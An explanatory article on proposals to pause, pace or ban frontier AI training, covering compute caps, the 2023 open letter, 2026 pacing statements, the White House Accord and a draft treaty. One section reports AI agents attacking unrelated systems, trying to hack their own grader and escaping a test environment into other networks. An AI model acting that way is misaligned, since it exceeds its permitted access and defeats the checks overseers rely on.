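# Temporary and Permanent Pauses on Frontier AI Training

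## What a pause on frontier AI training means

A pause on frontier AI training is a halt to training new AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones yet built. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build these frontier models. A pause would not cover the many smaller models that universities and firms build for narrower jobs. Proposals range from a voluntary six-month stop to an international treaty with inspectors in data centres. Some people would only slow frontier training, some would ban it permanently, and others want it to continue.

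The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. A fair part of the debate since then comes from the word "pause", which covers proposals that have little in common.

### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In pre-training, the long first stage, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Post-training consists of further rounds of training that make the network better at following instructions and reasoning through problems. Running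 the finished model is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power, or compute, than running it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. Few organisations can assemble enough chips for training. Inspectors may be able to count the chips, because they come from a small number of factories, which depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. But a finished model is a file. The weights of the top openly published models come to around one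 terabyte, and Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, a government may have no way to show its rivals that every copy is gone.

This is why most proposals for a halt target training and let people keep using existing models. The distinction between training and use has become less clear, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs. AI systems may also become able to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Such a system could find better algorithms through inference alone, which a ban on large training runs would not prevent.

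### Three questions in one word

"Pause" leaves open, to begin with, what stops. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and added that they did not mean AI development in general. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, would stop more. In their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons. A developer whose model fails stops training it and similar models, holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and publishes no related research. (Whether the research itself should stop too, they are less sure.)

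Pauses also differ in who stops. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one company stops first, and the others follow when they hear of the failed test. Among countries, who needs to stop depends on how quickly the others would catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to reach every country. Marginal Revolution's sceptical post *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) asks whether a two-country deal would need capital controls to keep American money out of foreign chip factories, and revoked passports to keep researchers at home. If so, perhaps every country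 able to host large data centres would have to sign.

The least specified part of a halt is how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once the parties meet it, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. An agreement might also expire on a set date or have no exit at all. Finke places in this last category the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2023 proposal never to develop AI beyond certain levels of capability.

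Most proposals fall into four positions. Pacing slows the improvement of frontier models without stopping training. A temporary pause is meant to end, either on a fixed date or when stated conditions are met, and the second kind is called a conditional halt. A permanent ban has no planned end and may cover all frontier training or only a stated level of capability.

| Position | Example | What stops | Who stops | How it ends |
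|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | OpenAI's suggestion, which the 2023 letter quotes, of limiting growth in the compute behind new models | Nothing; growth slows | The most advanced developers, by agreement | There is no halt to end |
| Temporary pause | The 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, with governments to step in if they refuse | After at least six months |
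| Conditional halt | The draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | A coalition under US and Chinese leadership, meant to take in all countries | When development can go ahead safely |
| Permanent ban | Aguirre's 2023 proposal, as Finke describes it | Development beyond certain levels of capability | Everyone | Never |

The names people give their proposals do not always match these rows. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This was a conditional halt, because the signatories named two conditions for lifting it, a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The 2023 letter is also hard to classify. Its signatories asked for a pause of at least six months, but they also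 wrote that powerful systems should go ahead "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which could fairly be read as a condition with no date attached.

### How a compute cap works, and why it leaks

Many proposals for a halt use a compute cap, a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train one model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Their ceiling is low enough to prohibit repeating some training that developers had already done by 2025, such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

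To enforce a pause, governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and then track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored building. Inside monitored buildings, inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

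*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues for regulating compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, even though the worry is about what the model can do. It reasons that tests of dangerous capabilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for, whereas regulators can measure compute and limit it before the model exists. The paper acknowledges that compute is an indirect proxy for capability. The two have risen together in the past, with the compute used to train top models growing about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

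A compute cap alone does not stop progress, as Finke states, because developers also improve their algorithms and training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress either by the fall in compute needed for a given capability or by the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. The second measure applies under a cap, because the cap holds compute fixed.

The size of the leak depends on the rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. If that continued under a cap, then after *t* months a run at the limit would be worth

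cap × 2^(*t* / 8.4)

in the compute of the day the cap began. Over five years that is a factor of about 140, so a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match what had once taken 1.4 × 10^26. The estimate is loose: its 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, gives anything from 18-fold to 10,000-fold over the same five years. Other published estimates that Barnett collects run from 3-fold to 60-fold in a single year.

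These figures come from a period in which training runs kept growing, and they may not hold if that growth stops. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many gains appear mainly at large scale. A published estimate puts the improvement over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold. If this holds, freezing the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. However, 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the proposed ceiling, and the result doesn't show how strong the effect is near that ceiling. The paper also attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all current models use. Progress that depends so heavily on a single change is hard to extrapolate in either direction.

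One response to more efficient training is to keep lowering the compute cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the cap whenever a model reaches a known score with less compute than before. The other response is to restrict research, which Scher and colleagues include in their draft and Barnett thinks is necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. The scope of a pause therefore depends on its length. A six-month pause can leave research unrestricted, but a ten-year pause would need rules on what researchers may study and publish, which is much more to ask of a government.

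### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The letter of 22 March 2023 was modest by comparison. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause at once, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors would check. The signatories also wanted governments to create new regulators, track large pools of compute, and establish liability for harm, among other measures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, signed, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

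No pause followed. By the end of that month, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai was reluctant to pause. Six months on, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead", but judged that the organisers might be winning a longer fight. Polls showed that voters were afraid of AI, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since GPT-4 had come out just before the letter and would have unsettled people anyway. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

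That same month, a group of researchers and activists debated the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people regularly discuss risks from AI. They all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was, according to *Pause For Thought*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The post sorts their views into five positions.

None of the participants defended the simple six-month pause, though many had signed the letter. Companies would probably need that long to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause might not delay them. It might instead do harm through what the participants called overhang. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, and developers would use all that progress at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump that is harder to manage than gradual change. Rivals who ignored the pause would also catch up. A "surgical"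 pause was meant to avoid the waste by starting just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and by lasting no longer than the leader's head start. This requires knowing when to start and how big the head start is, and perhaps nobody would know either. David Manheim preferred a "regulatory" pause, lasting until governments had an agency able to vet frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, a position that appeals to people who expect advanced AI to fool any regulator.

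Nora Belrose opposed any pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* she argued that a global pause was unlikely to be achieved, and that the means of enforcing one would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Manheim thought many opponents were arguing against something other than what supporters proposed. He also accepted Belrose's view that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and much less about values. The people who wanted a pause were those who expected alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) to go badly.

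The demand became stricter in 2025, with a call to prohibit superintelligence that eventually gathered more than 134,000 signatures. In September 2026 it became milder again, when world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing.

People arguing about a pause worry about two mistakes that might be impossible to undo. One is training a dangerous system, since copies of the weights could spread beyond anyone's reach or the system could resist being switched off. The other is banning the training, since governments might be unable to lift the ban. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*) pointed out in the 2023 debate that some moratoria that began as temporary measures have never ended.

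## Slowing development without stopping it

Pacing appeals to people who worry about both banning frontier training and continuing it at full speed. It leaves no ban for governments to lift later, and if models improve slowly enough, safety work may keep up with them. By the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly supported the idea. Their companies have so far slowed down by weeks, and critics doubt that such short delays help much.

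### An option to buy time

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development, though this support would not itself slow any training runs.

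The signatories wanted an option because they did not know how fast things would move. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, but nobody can say how much this will accelerate progress. It might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, in which case governments and companies would need time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, though, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. A person can sign this without believing that the moment to stop has come. (Some of them probably do believe it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a personal comment beside his signature, called the situation "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".)

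The main argument for building such tools early is that they may not be ready in time otherwise. The chip counts and inspections that a halt depends on take time to set up, as do tests that rival governments accept. If the evidence of danger arrives once AI systems are already doing most of the research, governments may have only months to act. A government without these tools would then have to choose between a crude emergency ban and letting development continue. If the danger never comes, the preparation will have required some money and some intrusion into data centres. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said in his comment on the statement that the tools have to exist "before we need them".

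Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, makes a more general version of the argument in his essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He names three things that decide whether people can develop AI safely: progress on safety techniques, the ability to judge how risky the next step would be, and the ability to hold development back when that step is too risky, which he calls capability restraint. Good safety techniques reduce the need for restraint. But if the techniques turn out to be poor and people have no capacity for restraint, they would go ahead even after judging the risk accurately. So even an optimist about alignment has a reason to want that capacity, in case the evidence gets worse.

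Carlsmith also distinguishes idealized restraint from real restraint. In the ideal case, every developer slows at the right moment, spends the time on safety and speeds up again once the risk has fallen. Real governments might start too early or too late, miss some developers, obstruct safety research along with everything else, or use the controls against their political opponents. So even if restraint would be good in the ideal case, a particular law might not be. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar warning when he signed the employees' statement. He wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

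The main weakness of the case for building the tools now is that whoever controls tools that can slow every AI developer can also decide who gets to have AI. In 2023, this was much of what Belrose feared about enforcing a pause. Governments that own the tools may be tempted to use them. The nearly 1,400 signatories did not say who should control the tools or what evidence should trigger their use, and so many people probably could not have agreed on an answer.

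### Two events and three steps

In September 2026, Amodei went from asking for an option to asking for a slowdown. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that investment in safety is no longer enough. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, but two developments have changed his mind about slowing down now.

One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. OpenAI was seeing something similar. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that the company counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. On the day OpenAI published that figure, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the whole industry to slow down.

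The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that is no better aligned. He thinks that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

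That last part is a forecast that depends on capabilities growing faster than alignment improves. The incident is better evidence for the narrower claim that developers cannot yet reliably keep their agents to the tasks they set. Other companies have had the same problem. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

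Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
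3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The order makes sense, though it is not strict. A promise to go slowly achieves little if competitors cannot tell whether the company is keeping it, and evaluators working inside the company are well placed to tell. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else. The agreement among companies is harder because competitors who agree to limit their progress may be breaking competition law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver from the US government, and that there is nobody to ask for one in Europe.

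Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Pacing in this sense "does not mean halting model training". He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within days. Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026) quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give independent evaluators the same access. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman also acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to keep public confidence in American AI companies.

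Both companies then acted on the first step. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, including METR. OpenAI's terms allow it to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

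### The White House Accord

The companies agreed to less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

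Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes any problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

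None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did acknowledge that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

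Supporters of pacing can still find parts of it useful. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, although an auditor who visits to check the controls may see much less than an evaluator who works in the building. The six competitors' regular safety meetings also give them at least one place where they could discuss speed. Discussing it has not been easy so far. In October, Altman took his employees through three proposals that the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

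### Five principles and a waiting period

Since the Accord was voluntary and had no speed limit, Amodei now asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

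Amodei wants the law to be a minimum. He argues that American states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who is usually critical of the AI companies, quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and agrees with both points.

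The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data or to make their chips' calculations more efficient, and Amodei sees no harm in this. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involved or able to follow the process. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He says that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon, and he thinks any company would be wrong to try it. A law has to draw a line somewhere between the two. He suggests requiring a company that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

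In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make AI safe. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop.

Amodei objects to a pause on present evidence, but he concedes in brackets that different evidence would justify one. Anthropic would be judging that evidence about its own product, which is worth a great deal of money to it, and its rivals would carry on if it stopped alone. A company that means such a promise should want there to be a shared means of stopping, which Amodei signed in support of in July.

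### What the companies have actually done

Anthropic announced two measures alongside the essay. The first is a small version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step.

The second is Anthropic's decision to delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment, and better security for the model's weights, than it had at the time. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied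 by January. Although Amodei objects to pausing, this is a conditional halt on a very small scale, in which one company has stopped one stage of training until it judges that it has met a condition.

It is unclear how much work the delay stopped. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Since recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, a company could hold off pretraining and still make its models much better. There is some evidence against this reading. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. They came from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning, which is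 a large part of post-training. Moving them would be a large sacrifice if the delay were only for show. The METR staff inside the company could presumably find out how much stopped, and this may be the first real test of how useful embedded evaluators are.

OpenAI has also slowed down, though it has given fewer details. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and lost ground to competitors as a result. If the two pauses overlapped, each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Neither pause required a signed agreement, and nothing obliges either company to pause again.

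OpenAI's idea of pacing differs from Anthropic's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limit would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified where the threshold lies or what counts as passing.

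A waiting period limits how quickly one model can contribute to the next, but it doesn't cap how capable models may become, as a threshold does. Thresholds seem to address people's worries more directly, since the danger comes from what models can do. They are also harder to agree on, because someone has to measure capability and decide how much is too much, whereas a 90-day wait only requires counting days. A threshold that developers cannot pass also works as a halt, and OpenAI's proposal could become a halt if the safeguards never became good enough.

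OpenAI also has an aim that conflicts with this one. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026), which proposes shared international standards, its first stated goal is to build an automated AI researcher and use it to help with alignment work, while finding ways to keep people involved. That may be a sound plan for alignment, but an automated AI researcher is also the technology that the employees' statement was about.

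### Whether a few weeks matter

Olle Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. After Amodei's first essay, he compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei was proposing to slow down to perhaps 50, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 50 had been too generous and 85 was closer.

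Häggström supports this with some arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and nothing advances during each 14-day wait, then the waits delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He considers both assumptions favourable to Amodei.

The second one certainly is, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, then a wait of *w* days sets the work back by only

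*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days. When the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs seven days. When it adds a tenth, the wait costs little more than one.

The same sum is kinder to the waiting period that Amodei wants in law:

| Waiting period | Delay over six generations if all progress stops | Delay if each new model doubles research speed | Most generations a year, if each helps build the next |
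|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 84 days | 42 days | 26 |
| 60 days (lower legal proposal) | 360 days | 180 days | 6 |
| 90 days (upper legal proposal) | 540 days | 270 days | 4 |

Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Only the legal version comes close to that, and only under the generous assumption, while Anthropic's own rule falls far short.

The last column shows that a waiting period is better at slowing very rapid development. A short wait hardly matters while a new generation takes many months to build. If AI systems could build their successors in a week, a 60-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from about 50 to six. The delay also grows with *r*, so it is short when new models are only slightly better and long when each one is a large jump. A waiting period is therefore a more sensible way to prevent a runaway than the 84-day figure makes it seem.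 With a 14-day wait, though, there could still be 26 generations in a year, which most people would consider fast.

Amodei defends the six-week delay differently, calling it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Häggström could reply that this measures how much of its lead Anthropic gave up, while the rest of the world cares about how much safer the delay made it. Six weeks is enough time to tighten the security around a set of weights, but it seems unlikely to be enough to solve an alignment problem that has resisted years of work.

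Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei would like the longer waiting periods but will not adopt them unless his competitors have to too. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay its destruction. He wants the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position that supporters and critics call SURA.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, gives the best reply to this.

 

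Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic reaches the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a less careful company does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in the race gives an overall chance of about 67%, and dropping out gives 60%. On these figures, stopping alone is a bad choice, even though staying in still leaves about a one-in-three chance of disaster. Asking for a law that slows everyone while refusing to slow much alone is therefore consistent.

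The figures are only illustrative, and they treat the other developers' 60% chance of success as fixed, although Anthropic's presence in the race may affect it. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race as well. If its departure slowed the others or alarmed governments into acting, and so raised the others' chance of success by more than seven points, stopping would be the better choice. Amodei believes Anthropic has the opposite influence, because competitors copy its safety practices when they see those practices attracting job candidates. Neither side has a measurement of this influence.

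Short delays may also be useful as practice. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly in the hope that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Under a 14-day rule, Anthropic has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. A 90-day law would require the same decisions. However, this argument for short delays works only if the waits get longer, and so far only the companies being delayed can lengthen them.

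## A long halt that ends when conditions are met

Waiting periods of 14 or 90 days make sense if developers mostly know how to make AI safe and only need time to do it. Many people think nobody knows how, and that finding out could take decades. They want governments to hold AI below superintelligence until researchers have solved the problem, and then to let development resume. They disagree about when to stop, as some would stop now and others would let AI improve until it matches the best human experts.

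### A prohibition with two conditions

The demand with the widest support comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and most scientists agree that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably".

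Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped found the field, among the Statement's early signatories. By the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the Statement, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The list crosses political lines, although people can agree on a sentence more easily than on a treaty.

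The institute also released a poll. According to a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until someone has proved it safe, and 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the 64% as agreement with the Statement. That reading is a little generous, because wanting proof of safety covers only one of the two conditions, and some of these respondents might change their minds if the proof took thirty years.

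The signatories did not say how far short of superintelligence developers should stop. A government could comply by freezing AI at its present level or just before it reaches superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would do the first, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, would do something close to the second.

### Stopping before the danger

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement in November 2025 to show what such a prohibition could look like. Many experts put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues seem more pessimistic, but they think a 10% chance is enough to justify a prohibition. They point out that governments already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

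The draft has fifteen articles, according to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. Article I bars participating countries from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. They do not have to enforce this on countries outside the agreement, but they must help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against those countries.

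The draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and sets a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, and the two rules reinforce each other. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a secret run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 of them would take two years if the chips never idled, and four years at a more realistic half speed. Finishing sooner would require more chips, which would make the violation easier to detect.

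Better algorithms would undo this, as they would any fixed cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the allowance of 16 chips would have to fall below one H100 within three years and to about a fifteenth of an H100 within five. That is roughly the computing power of a good gaming computer. Governments would then have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong.

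Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. Governments might get little warning of the next discovery like it. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would achieve nothing. Banning only research would also fail, because developers could train existing designs on more and more chips.

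So the draft restricts both. Researchers could not work on making general AI more capable, or on anything that would help people evade the inspectors. They could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. Scher and colleagues propose these restrictions reluctantly, and call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

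Supporters of this kind of halt want it to come early, partly because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. An early halt is also far less intrusive, because until a dangerous model exists, governments only have to prevent training, and people can keep using the AI they have. Once one exists, anyone with a copy can do harm by running it, so inspectors would also have to control what people run. The same controls would be needed for a model that can do most AI research.

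It may already be late for this, given how much of OpenAI's work AI agents were doing by the autumn of 2026. If governments adopted the draft now, they might have to restrict the use of existing models in AI research, which the draft is not designed to do. Scher and colleagues wrote that the agreement would probably be sufficient if implemented soon, but warned that the technical situation could get worse if governments waited.

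They expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and it might take much longer. They prefer an agreement that can last, since world leaders could later decide that a shorter halt had been enough. This assumes leaders would find it easy to end a halt early. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.

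One objection to a long halt is that AI could do the alignment research, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think this could work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. The first human-level AIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The AIs might also be misaligned, and people would then depend on systems they could not trust. The AI Futures Project's plan is based on taking this gamble carefully.

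### Stopping at the level of top human experts

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario of what it thinks governments should do. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, Plan A delays the arrival of superintelligence to 2040, from 2030 without government action.

The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, declare their chips, and stop all new training while they negotiate the rules. Training starts again in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. Companies have to publish how they train their models but keep the weights private. The ceiling stops rising around 2035, when AI can outdo top human experts at almost everything. It stays at that level until 2040, when the governments lift the pause and development continues to superintelligence.

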